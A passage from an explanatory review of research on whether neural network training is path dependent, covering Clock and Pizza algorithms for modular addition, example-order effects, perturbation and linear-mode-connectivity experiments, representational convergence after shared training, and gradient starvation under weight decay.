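$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$$

and two ReLU units can produce an absolute value. The approximation is rough (at 30 degrees the left side is 0.37 and the right side 0.5), but trained networks combine many units. Zhong and colleagues took one network apart and found 44 units working on a single circle, which together came close to the right curve.

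Modulo 12, the scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer $c$ are

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{12}\qquad\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{12}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{12}$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. For 8 + 6 it is 0.87, so the right answer scores 0.87 instead of 1, and the nearest wrong answers score 0.75 instead of 0.87. The ranking is the same, but the gap is narrower. For 1 + 7 the factor is zero, because the numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but the two sums have different answers, 8 and 10, so the Pizza cannot solve either with this circle.

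No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but the most nearly opposite pairs keep only about 3 per cent of their score. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent.

### Evidence for two algorithms

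Zhong and colleagues compared a one-layer transformer with standard attention to one with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight and so cannot multiply them together.

The first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in each of the two input numbers' embeddings (the learned lists of activations that represent them). These responses are the score's gradients. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a change in either one has the same effect, whereas the Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 99.37 per cent with constant attention and 33.36 per cent with standard attention.

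The second measure, distance irrelevance, tests for the Pizza's extra factor. It is the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread over all pairs. A value near zero means the difference almost completely determines the score. The constant-attention network had a value of 0.17, within the range of 0 to 0.4 typical of the Pizza, and the standard network had a value of 0.85.

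Zhong and colleagues also isolated three circles in the constant-attention network and compared the resulting scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance for each circle, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

This last result is strong evidence that the constant-attention network runs the Pizza algorithm. The evidence that the standard network runs the Clock algorithm is weaker. It comes from Nanda and colleagues' earlier analysis of similar networks and from the absence of the Pizza's two signatures, which a third algorithm might also lack.

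### What switches the algorithm

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and learned attention. The blend replaces the attention pattern $M$ with

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

where $J$ is a table of ones and $\alpha$ is the attention rate. In networks of width 128, low rates led to the Pizza and high rates to the Clock, with a clear transition between them. When they also varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to reach the Clock. Their explanation is that widening a network strengthens its ordinary layers more than its attention, and the ordinary layers favour the Pizza.

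These experiments show that architecture affects the algorithm, but they don't establish path dependence. The results would still show a clear boundary between Clock and Pizza if each combination of width and attention rate allowed only one algorithm, whatever the seed and the order of the examples. Evidence for several stable states has to come from repeated runs with the same architecture and training settings, preferably close to the boundary.

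Zhong and colleagues provide little of this, because they drew a new attention rate at random for each run. They came closest in an experiment with standard attention and a width of 1,024, where they obtained a Pizza "after several tries". The seed therefore made some difference at that setting, but they do not report how many tries they made or what the other networks learned. Those networks may not have been Clocks, since only 34 per cent of all the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks use for later work.

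In one training run with standard attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually disappeared. The pattern was therefore not stable in that run, and inspecting the network early would have given the wrong impression of its final circuit.

The other observation is that extra circles formed early in training in runs with constant attention. Numbers that were nearly opposite on the main circles lay close together on these, which helped with the sums the main circles handled badly. In one network after 600 passes through the data, removing one of these extra circles lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. In a finished network, removing all three lowered it only from 100 to 99.7 per cent, although they were still visible in the embeddings. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that weight decay had pruned the circuits that used them. If so, the remaining circles were a trace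 of earlier training that had almost no effect on the finished network's answers.

### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same general plan, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem in breaking a sum into smaller sums. For example, 8 + 6 modulo 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so it must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number in both lists.

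Since 59 is prime, it has no such smaller sums. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace the exact sets with approximate ones, sets of numbers that lie close together on a given circle. At frequency 17, for example, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because $17\times7=119$ is one more than twice 59. A unit that responds most strongly to an answer of 10 also responds to 3 and 17, and less strongly to 55 and 24. At another frequency, 10 has different neighbours. When the network adds the scores from several frequencies, the right answer gets the highest total because it is the only one that scores highly at all of them.

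They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random for a modulus of $n$. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the highest possible score if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

A 50% chance of a lead of one tenth requires 4 frequencies when the modulus is 59 and 8 when it is 5,900. In the experiments, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus in Clock networks, Pizza networks and multilayer perceptrons (networks with no attention).

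Broad evidence supports the general plan. McCracken and colleagues replaced the units of trained networks with fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent across many training settings and depths. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all the architectures preferred frequencies that give exact sets.

However, networks that share a plan this general may still have different circuits. McCracken and colleagues compare the plan to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. They write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features the plan needs. Their result therefore rules out many solutions, such as a table of memorised answers, but is compatible with everything Zhong and colleagues reported.

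### The original networks re-examined

In a later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, much the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks have the same representation as well as the same general plan. They concentrate on the first layer of units after attention, where the two algorithms should differ most.

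Their analysis depends on a model of a single unit, which they call a simple neuron. Before the ReLU, its total input is

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R)$$

where $\theta_a=2\pi fa/n$ is the position of $a$ on the circle for frequency $f$, $\theta_b$ is the position of $b$, and the phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ set which values of $a$ and $b$ the unit responds to most strongly. All the units with the same frequency form a cluster, and the shape of the cluster's representation depends on how the two phases are related.

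If the phases of each unit are equal, $\phi^L=\phi^R=\phi$, its input becomes

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

Every unit in the cluster then computes a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. Across all pairs of numbers, these sums fill a disc. Each sum is twice the midpoint that the Pizza uses, so pairs of opposite numbers again end up at the centre.

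If the phases vary independently, the cluster needs four quantities, $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. These keep the positions of the two numbers separate, and the result is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are at different points on it.

Neither case can produce the Clock, which would need $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ at this stage. That term contains products of the coordinates of $a$ and $b$, but a simple neuron only adds a function of $a$ to a function of $b$. This result follows from modeling units as simple neurons, so the claim that the Clock does not arise in practice depends on whether real units fit that assumption.

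To check, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, they took the cluster for one frequency and measured how much of its variation lay in a plane. In both, over 99 per cent did, and the points formed a disc. The units in the Clock network also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, as expected of a Pizza. This is good evidence that attention in that network did not do the multiplication that the Clock requires, at least for the cluster they examined.

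They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds. Two kinds were the transformers with constant and standard attention. The other two had no attention, and either added the embeddings of the two numbers or concatenated them (placed them side by side as separate inputs). For each unit, they recorded the pair of numbers that activated it most. They then measured the distance between the distributions of these pairs in different kinds of network, where 0 means identical. The two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.21 away from the concatenating networks.

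A further test counted the loops and enclosed spaces in the representations of 100 networks of each kind at each of three depths. A disc has no loops, a circle has one, and a torus has two and an enclosed space. In the first layer, the representations were mostly discs in both kinds of transformer and the adding networks, and tori in the concatenating networks. In later layers, all of them tended towards a circle, where position depends only on the answer.

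A separate study, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), gives some support to this picture. It reports that each of the 512 units in a trained network had a single frequency and an output phase twice its input phase. Each unit therefore carries out the angle-doubling step of the Pizza algorithm.

### What still differs

Some differences between the two kinds of transformer remain in the re-analysis. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the original measures to their own networks, the distance between constant and standard attention was about 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.77 for gradient symmetricity. In their tables, they describe the second figure as a very strong difference, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the two are very close on every metric.

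They also found that a few units in the standard-attention networks respond partly to the sum $a+b$, as units in a Clock would. They describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinearity, which does some multiplication but not enough for every unit to use. A network could therefore have a disc in its first layer and still produce scores that depend less on $a-b$ than a pure Pizza's would. This would explain why Zhong and colleagues' measures separated the two networks so clearly.

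The 703 networks of each kind used different training settings from those of Zhong and colleagues, including a different optimiser and weight penalty. Only the two downloaded networks came from the original experiments. It is plausible that the full Clock never arises naturally under the settings the group tested, but this is less certain across the whole range of widths and attention rates in the 2023 study.

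The concatenating networks differ more fundamentally, because a torus preserves information that a disc loses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still place them in one family, since flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. This criterion excludes the Clock's circle, which no such flattening produces, but it is loose. The torus contains the positions of both inputs in full, so meeting the criterion only means that the first layer adds functions of each input without multiplying them.

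Whether two networks have "the same solution" thus depends on the level of description:

| Level of description | Constant and standard attention | Added and concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, once every sum is correct | same | same |
| General plan of combining several frequencies | same | same |
| First-layer shape for one frequency | mostly a disc in both | disc in one, torus in the other |
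| How much the scores depend on $a-b$ | overlapping but different | strongly in one, weakly in the other |

Both columns compare architectures, so neither shows that a single set-up has several stable states. Comparing seeds of one architecture is more relevant, and there the first-layer shape was usually the same. Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance did vary among the standard-attention networks, but their values covered a wide range between those of the adding and concatenating networks, which looks more like a spectrum than two clusters.

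Networks trained from different seeds also differ in which frequencies they use, but some of these differences are only a matter of labelling. Multiplying every number by 7, modulo 59, leaves all sums correct and turns a wave of frequency 17 into one of frequency 1. Two networks that each used a single frequency would therefore have the same solution with the numbers renamed. Two networks that each use several frequencies can both add correctly and still differ in a way that no renaming removes, because renaming multiplies all the frequencies by the same factor.

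### The same features at different cost

Two networks can learn the same features but differ in how compactly they encode them. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily, with training and test performance improving together. Both kinds learned the same features. But in one regime of steady learning, the researchers could compress the network to a twenty-fifth of its original size, five times the compression they achieved after grokking.

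*Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by much the same group (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton), reports this pattern for three tasks: modular addition, handwritten digits and the Ising model. The Ising model describes a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down, and the network had to recognise which phase a snapshot of the grid came from. By either route, it learned to calculate the snapshot's energy. The encodings differed in efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

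On these tasks, the route made no difference to the features learned but a large difference to efficiency. The experimenters deliberately induced the two kinds of learning, so the result compares two ways of training and does not measure how much repeated runs of one procedure vary.

### When the order of examples sets the frequency

The most direct test of the path on this task changes only the order of the examples. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, a preprint by an independent researcher, trained two-layer transformers to add modulo 9,973. The training set had 300,000 pairs, about 0.3 per cent of all the possible ones. Four networks had the same starting weights, examples and settings, and differed only in the order of the examples:

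| Order of the examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of $a$ divided by 99, then by $a$; repeated on every pass | 99.5% on new pairs after 487 passes |
| One random order, repeated on every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random order on every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% after 5,000 passes, no better than chance |

By the third pass, the strongest frequency in the first network's embeddings was 101. LeDoux relates this to the sorting rule, since 9,973 divided by 99 is about 101. Within each block of the sorted list, $a$ increases by 99 at each step. On the circle for frequency 101, a step of 99 is 1.003 full turns, so successive values of $a$ land in almost the same place. The other strong frequencies came from repeatedly doubling 101. The network with one repeated random order settled first on frequency 2,205 and later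 relied most on 3,234, neither of which belongs to that series.

LeDoux's explanation starts from how one batch changes the gradient of the next. After a step on batch A, the gradient of batch B is approximately

$$\nabla L_B(\theta)-\eta H_B(\theta)\nabla L_A(\theta)$$

where $H_B$ describes how the gradient of batch B changes as the weights move. The second term depends on which batch came first. With a new random order on every pass these terms tend to cancel, whereas a repeated order can make them add up in a consistent direction. LeDoux estimates that the part of the gradient that depends on order makes up about 85 per cent of its size. But the figure was similar for all four orders, including the two that failed, so its size alone does not explain the results.

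The sorted order produced frequency 101 on all six seeds that LeDoux tried, although each had different starting weights and a different sample of pairs. One of the six stalled at 20 to 25 per cent accuracy. Someone who compared only those seeds would conclude that the frequency doesn't depend on the path, but changing the order shows that it does. This illustrates the argument of the commenter on the 2022 post that agreement between seeds does not rule out path dependence.

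LeDoux ran the two unsuccessful orders with only one seed each, and the network with a new random order might have generalised if trained for more than 5,000 passes, as networks do in grokking. The effect was also much smaller on an easier version of the task, with a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of the possible pairs. Networks generalised there with or without a repeated order, and repeating it made training only about 20 per cent faster. LeDoux also kept the sorted order throughout training, so the experiment does not show whether frequency 101 would have survived if shuffling had started after the first few passes.

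## Do early differences survive further training?

Researchers disturb training at different points and compare the finished networks to find out how late in a run the outcome can still change. They also train two networks differently at first, then give both the same data to see whether shared training removes an existing difference.

### The chaotic and stable phases

Frankle and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network partway, made two copies, and finished training each with a different order of examples and different random image augmentations. They called the network stable when copied if the error rose by less than 2 per cent along the straight line between the two copies' final weights.

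Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, applied the method to ResNet-20 and several other image classifiers. Copies made at the very start of training ended up in different basins. When the researchers made the copies after two or three of the 200 passes through the data, the barrier between the trained copies was almost gone. They describe training as a short chaotic phase, in which random events determine the final basin, followed by a long stable phase.

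Fort and colleagues also measured how often the finished copies gave different labels to the same test picture. Even copies in the same basin sometimes did, though less often than copies in different basins, and copies made later in training differed less often. A shrinking step size cannot explain this, because the researchers kept the step size constant in this experiment and trained until the distances between copies stopped changing.

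The features also keep changing after the basin is fixed. The sensitivity of the outputs to each weight, which is constant in the linearised regime, changed very quickly during the chaotic phase, then more slowly but steadily for the rest of the run.

### Disturbing a single run

In Fort and colleagues' experiment, the copies see different batches, which adds new random differences at every step, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of one early event. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues removed this later randomness. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end on the same batches, in the same order and with the same alterations to the images. Without the weight change, the two copies stayed identical, so any difference at the end came from that change.

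Kwok and colleagues measured the size of each disturbance relative to the size of the network's starting weights. The 0.01 per cent mentioned earlier, for the disturbance that led to a large barrier in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, is therefore the relative size of the change, not the share of weights changed. In a further test, they altered a single weight by a similarly tiny amount, well below the rounding noise of ordinary computer hardware, and a barrier still appeared.

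The sensitivity fell quickly. The same small disturbances produced much lower barriers when they came 0.5 per cent of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000. After the halfway point, only a disturbance 10 per cent the size of the starting weights still produced a barrier. Stability therefore kept increasing throughout the run, well after Fort and colleagues' copies began to share a basin.

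Reordered units probably do not explain the barriers. The two copies began with the same units in the same places, and the best reordering Kwok and colleagues found did not lower the barrier at all, although a better search might have. The copies' representations also differed more after earlier and larger disturbances. Averaging the two networks' outputs improved accuracy more when their representations were less alike, as one would expect if the networks made different mistakes.

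A standard approximation shows how training can enlarge a small difference or remove it. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the two copies along one direction in weight space, and let $h$ be the curvature of the loss in that direction. One step of gradient descent then gives

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(1-\eta h)\,\delta_t$$

Where the loss curves downwards, $h$ is negative and the gap grows. If $\eta h=-0.01$, the gap grows about 21,000 times larger in 1,000 steps. Where the loss curves upwards, the gap shrinks, provided the steps are not too large. If $\eta h=0.01$, only 0.004 per cent of it remains after 1,000 steps. In a flat direction, the gap stays the same. The approximation explains why a tiny difference can grow, but not how it grows in practice. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially.

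The two-route model with weight decay behaves similarly. If the two weights start at 0.200 and 0.199, the first route eventually dominates. Raising the second weight by 0.002 at the start reverses this outcome, because the two weights are still nearly equal. Once the first weight has reached 0.997 and the second has faded, the same reversal takes a change about 500 times as large.

### What makes a run more stable

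The most stable architecture Kwok and colleagues tried had fewer but wider layers and a similar number of weights. Since they changed width and depth together, the result doesn't show which mattered. Stability also improved when they extended the warm-up, the opening period in which the step size rises gradually, from 2 to 20 per cent of training. Combining the longer warm-up with the wider, shallower network increased stability further, but barriers still appeared after disturbances at the very start.

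The paper is inconsistent about two other settings, batch size and weight decay. In the main text, larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, but in the appendix both effects are reversed. The inconsistency about weight decay matters for the question of stable representations, because weight decay made the end states stable in the two-route model.

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test and compared the copies at many points after the disturbance, including the end. They applied a disturbance of size $10^{-7}$ to two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and the older VGG-16. For VGG-16, a substantial barrier appeared only if they disturbed the network within the first 2,500 steps and compared the copies after step 2,500. The copies' outputs followed a similar pattern. For ResNet-20,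 the transition came between steps 100 and 500.

Because of this delay, an experimenter who compared two copies of VGG-16 at step 2,000 and stopped there would have found them much the same, and would have wrongly concluded that the disturbance had no effect.

These experiments are strong evidence that, in small image classifiers, the final weights and many individual predictions depend on minor early events. They are much weaker evidence that the separated copies divide up the task in different ways, because all the barriers and disagreements were measured on ordinary images and the experimenters did not check whether the copies relied on different features.

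### Pretrained networks

Pretraining largely took image classifiers past their chaotic phase in experiments by Kwok and colleagues, who pretrained the networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late checkpoint, disturbances of up to 1 per cent produced no measurable barrier.

The finished weights were nonetheless far apart. A disturbance of 0.001 per cent at the start of fine-tuning led to a final distance of 39.4 between the two sets of weights, and a disturbance 1,000 times as large led to 40.4. Even when two runs share a basin, a negligible initial difference can grow to nearly the same distance as a much larger one.

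Language models were less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers, meaning it was the most sensitive to disturbances during fine-tuning. On one of these tasks, QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, that checkpoint also reached the highest accuracy, 91 per cent compared with 84 per cent for the earliest checkpoint.

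They again saw stability fall after longer pretraining when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They tentatively suggest that the models had fitted the pretraining data too closely and become brittle. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, so the pattern needs confirmation. In every setting, though, earlier disturbances during fine-tuning led to larger barriers. A new training phase therefore seems to begin with its own sensitive period, even if pretraining settled long before.

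*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) looks for the same effect in language model pretraining. A disturbance of size $10^{-5}$ at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, while accuracy stayed at 56.0 per cent. Each PIQA question has two options, so 14 answers must have become right and 14 wrong. The same disturbance at step 4,000 changed none. The accuracy is only slightly better than guessing, and many of the answers were probably near-ties that a small change could flip. The comparison also came after a short stretch of further training, so it does not show that the differences lasted to the end.

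### Opposite orders followed by the same training

Experiments with tiny random disturbances show that early events can matter, but not whether a network keeps a trace of what it learned early. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested for such a trace using larger and more meaningful differences. Two small image classifiers started from identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with ten passes on each group, and the other learned the groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

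The shared phase is needed because a network that has just learned the digits 5 to 9 will have forgotten much of 0 to 4. Comparing the two networks straight after the separate phases would mostly show which digits each was trained on last. Mutlu also cleared the running averages of past gradients before the shared phase, so that only the weights could preserve effects of the earlier training.

Mutlu counted a pair as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks scored at least 97 per cent on the test pictures and their scores differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this rule within 10,000 updates. For every pair, Mutlu then calculated a history score from the CKA of two layers:

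$$H=1-\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{conv2}}+\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{fc1}}}{2}$$

Here conv2 is the second of two layers that scan the picture for local patterns, and fc1 is the layer just before the output. A score of zero means CKA detects no difference between the networks.

| Comparison | Pairs | Mean history score | Predictions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matched checkpoint | 16 | 0.139 | 3.1% |
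| After 10,000 shared updates | 20 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| After 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Upright and rotated digits, first matched checkpoint | 5 | 0.162 | 3.2% |
| After 50,000 updates, smaller steps, ReLU | 5 | 0.155 | 2.6% |
| After 50,000 updates, smaller steps, LeakyReLU | 5 | 0.115 | 1.4% |

In the rotated version, both early tasks used all ten digits, upright in one and turned 90 degrees in the other. The score was similar, so the result does not depend on the two tasks having different labels.

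The task is easy, so even networks that shared no mistakes would rarely disagree. After 10,000 updates, the networks with the two histories misclassified 1.40 and 1.52 per cent of the test pictures on average. Two networks can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they could disagree on at most 2.9 per cent of the pictures. They disagreed on 2.7 per cent. If the error and disagreement rates come from the same pictures, the paired networks shared very few of their mistakes.

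To test whether one history had left the network with less information about the digits, Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on the fc1 layer's activations. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the average accuracies for the two histories differed by only 0.09 percentage points. A formal test supported treating them as equivalent, using a margin of half a percentage point that Mutlu had set in advance. As far as a linear classifier could detect, the two histories therefore left the networks with nearly the same usable information, but arranged differently.

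Mutlu also replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which passes a small signal for negative inputs, to test whether inactive units were helping to preserve the difference. The history scores were almost the same after 10,000 updates, but by 50,000 the LeakyReLU networks scored 0.040 lower on average, and lower in all five pairs. The difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level on either of the usual tests, though one of them, the Wilcoxon test, cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with only five pairs. Mutlu treats the result as suggestive.

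The paper's experiments all use handwritten digits and one small architecture, and the long runs have only five pairs each. The networks were also trained without weight decay, which limits what we can learn from 50,000 updates, because little gradient remains to rearrange a network's representation once it fits nearly all its training pictures. In a nearly flat direction with $\eta h=0.00001$, the approximation above leaves 61 per cent of a gap after 50,000 steps.

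### The missing baseline

A more basic problem is that the history score might not depend on which digits the networks learned first. The score measures how far apart two networks are, and Kwok and colleagues' experiments show that changing a single weight can be enough to drive two networks apart. Learning the digits in opposite orders might do no more than separate the two runs early, in which case any other early disturbance might also have led to a score of about 0.139.

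To separate the two explanations, the experiment needs pairs of networks with the same history. Two networks would both learn 0 to 4, then 5 to 9, then all the digits, with a trivial change to one network's weights at the start. Two others would do the same in the reverse order. If $A$ and $B$ are the early tasks, $C$ is the shared phase and a prime marks the disturbed copy, the effect of the order is

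$$H(ABC,\,BAC)-\tfrac12\big[H(ABC,\,ABC')+H(BAC,\,BAC')\big]$$

If pairs with the same history scored 0.12 at the first matched checkpoint, the order would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.139, but nearly all of it if they scored 0.02. Mutlu's paper reports no such pairs. Running exactly the same training twice would not help, because the deterministic set-up would give a score of zero however sensitive the network is to small changes.

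Some of Mutlu's figures suggest that the baseline could be substantial. For the LeakyReLU comparison, Mutlu reduced the step size from 0.05 to 0.04 because the larger steps made some LeakyReLU runs fail. With ordinary ReLU units and the same pair of task orders, the smaller step size reduced the score after 50,000 updates from 0.190 to 0.155, nearly as large a change as switching to LeakyReLU produced. The score also rose on average between 10,000 and 50,000 updates, although Mutlu rightly says that five pairs are too few to establish a trend. The score should fall if the effect of the early tasks fades, but it could rise if the two runs drift apart for unrelated reasons.

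On the other hand, Mutlu's network is shallow, and in Kwok and colleagues' tests the wider, shallower network was more stable, so the baseline may be low. Without measuring it, we can conclude that shared training did not make the representations the same, but not that the order of the early tasks caused the remaining difference.

*When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) describes a design that can compare differences between training histories with differences within a single history. It uses three kinds of history, each made up of 12 short tasks, followed by a task common to all. Twelve networks go through each history with different starting weights and batches. At four checkpoints, a copy of each network trains for 100 updates on a new task, and the experimenters record how far its loss falls. Two networks that perform equally well may still learn at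 different speeds later, which CKA would not reveal.

### What a sound measurement requires

Besides the copying design described earlier, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend in their survey comparing runs that share a seed. On small tasks, they suggest using at least five seeds and reporting a confidence interval for the average effect. They also recommend measuring the networks' outputs alongside CKA. To claim that two procedures make no difference, the experimenter should choose a margin in advance and show that the confidence interval lies inside it. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough.

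Mutlu meets several of these requirements, including paired starting weights, confidence intervals and the equivalence test for the linear classifiers. But the main conclusion depends on CKA, and the long runs use only the minimum number of seeds.

The survey's own procedure does not fully solve the baseline problem either. It compares a control copy with an altered copy and allows the result to be a distance between their outputs. A distance cannot be negative, so even a meaningless alteration would appear to have an effect if training amplified it. A third copy with a trivial change would show how much distance to expect from amplification alone.

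The problem is smaller for measurements with a sign, such as the accuracy of one history minus the accuracy of the other, because chance differences are positive about as often as negative and cancel out across seeds. Mutlu made a measurement of this kind with linear classifiers. With only 50 labelled examples of each digit, networks that had learned 0 to 4 first had an advantage of 0.58 percentage points. When Mutlu repeated the test with five starting points for the classifier, the average advantage was 0.50 points, and networks that had learned 0 to 4 first did better in 15 of the 20 pairs. The effect is small and was clear at only one of the four amounts of data tested, but it is better evidence than the history score that the order mattered.

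### Traces of a particular history

Another way to show that an early difference survives is to check whether a network's history can be identified from the finished network. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (2026) trained two groups of networks on partly different CIFAR-10 images, then trained both groups on the same tasks. For each history, it fitted a set of directions in which representations tended to change, then tested how well these directions accounted for later changes in other networks.

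During a second common task, with the distinctive pictures still excluded, the directions from a network's own history covered its changes better than those from the other history. This held in all eight comparisons, which covered four architectures with six pairs of test seeds each. Where the paper gives figures, for MobileNet, the advantages were a modest 0.73 and 1.24 percentage points. This consistency across comparisons is stronger evidence than a difference in CKA, because random divergence alone would not be expected to produce it.

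*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) suggests how such traces can last. In its experiments, small recurrent networks trained for 30,000 passes on either a memory task or a decision task, and then all trained for another 30,000 to imitate the outputs of a fixed network. The paper summarises the weights with a set of quantities, only some of which affect the loss. After the shared task, the quantities that affect the loss had converged to the same values whichever task came first, but the others still differed depending on the first task.

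This is the flat case of the approximation above, where $h$ is zero and a gap neither grows nor shrinks. It also agrees with the earlier steering experiment on recurrent networks, in which each network kept the internal solution it had been steered to after further training. Shared training removes differences that affect its loss, but the loss provides no gradient for removing the rest. The remaining differences do not affect performance on the shared task, but they could affect how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs or learns the next task.

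## Is a starved feature lost, or only learned late?

Gradient starvation can leave a feature weak without making the outcome path dependent. *Gradient Starvation* defines the effect in the linearised regime with weight decay, where the order of learning cannot affect the final network. In that regime, the logistic loss is convex in the weights and the weight penalty is strictly convex, so their sum has only one minimum. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting weights. A strong feature still suppresses a weak one at that minimum, but by the same amount for every seed and every order of examples.

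### How weight decay erases history

In the road-sign model with output $3a\cdot\text{colour}+b\cdot\text{shape}$, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ gives the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt}=3r-\lambda a,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=r-\lambda b$$

where $r$ is the residual. Subtracting three times the second equation from the first removes the residual:

$$\frac{d(a-3b)}{dt}=-\lambda(a-3b)$$

The quantity $a-3b$ therefore shrinks to zero, and colour ends up contributing nine times as much as shape, whichever feature the network learned first. Suppose we train the network on shape alone until $b$ is 6, and then let it use colour as well. With $\lambda=0.01$, the size of $a-3b$ halves every 69 units of time. After about 95 units, the network classifies a blue octagon by its colour.

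Without weight decay, $a-3b$ stays at −18. Its influence fades only because both weights keep growing, and colour does not outweigh shape until the margin reaches 13.5. That takes about 73,000 units of time, compared with about 400 to learn shape. A run that stops before then produces a network that classifies by shape, even though the loss has only one preferred direction in the long run.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general result for linear models and data that such a model can classify without error. From any starting weights, gradient descent with a small enough constant step size gives

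$$w(t)=\hat{w}\log t+\rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set. Early events affect only $\rho(t)$, and the first term eventually outgrows it.

The logarithm comes from the shrinking residual. At a large margin $m$ the residual is about $e^{-m}$, so the margin grows at a rate of $ke^{-m}$ for some constant $k$. Then $e^m$ is roughly $kt$, and the residual falls as $1/t$. The weight on a weak feature accumulates this residual over time, so it grows as $\log t$. The weight never stops growing, but going from 1,000 steps to a million only doubles $\log t$, from 6.9 to 13.8. Over those steps the loss falls about a thousandfold, while the distance from the max-margin direction only halves.

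In a linear model, a starved feature is learned late, possibly too late to matter in practice. Even with more training, it may never determine an answer. In the road-sign model, shape keeps growing, but so does colour, and the ratio of colour to shape tends to nine to one. A starved feature catches up only if it is needed to classify the examples with the smallest margins, because those examples supply nearly all the gradient late in training. Soudry and colleagues also point out that other optimisers, such as Adam, change the solution that training approaches.

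### When starvation makes runs diverge

Training history has a permanent effect only if training changes the features themselves. This happens in the two-route model with three weights per route, where weight decay can permanently remove the weaker route.

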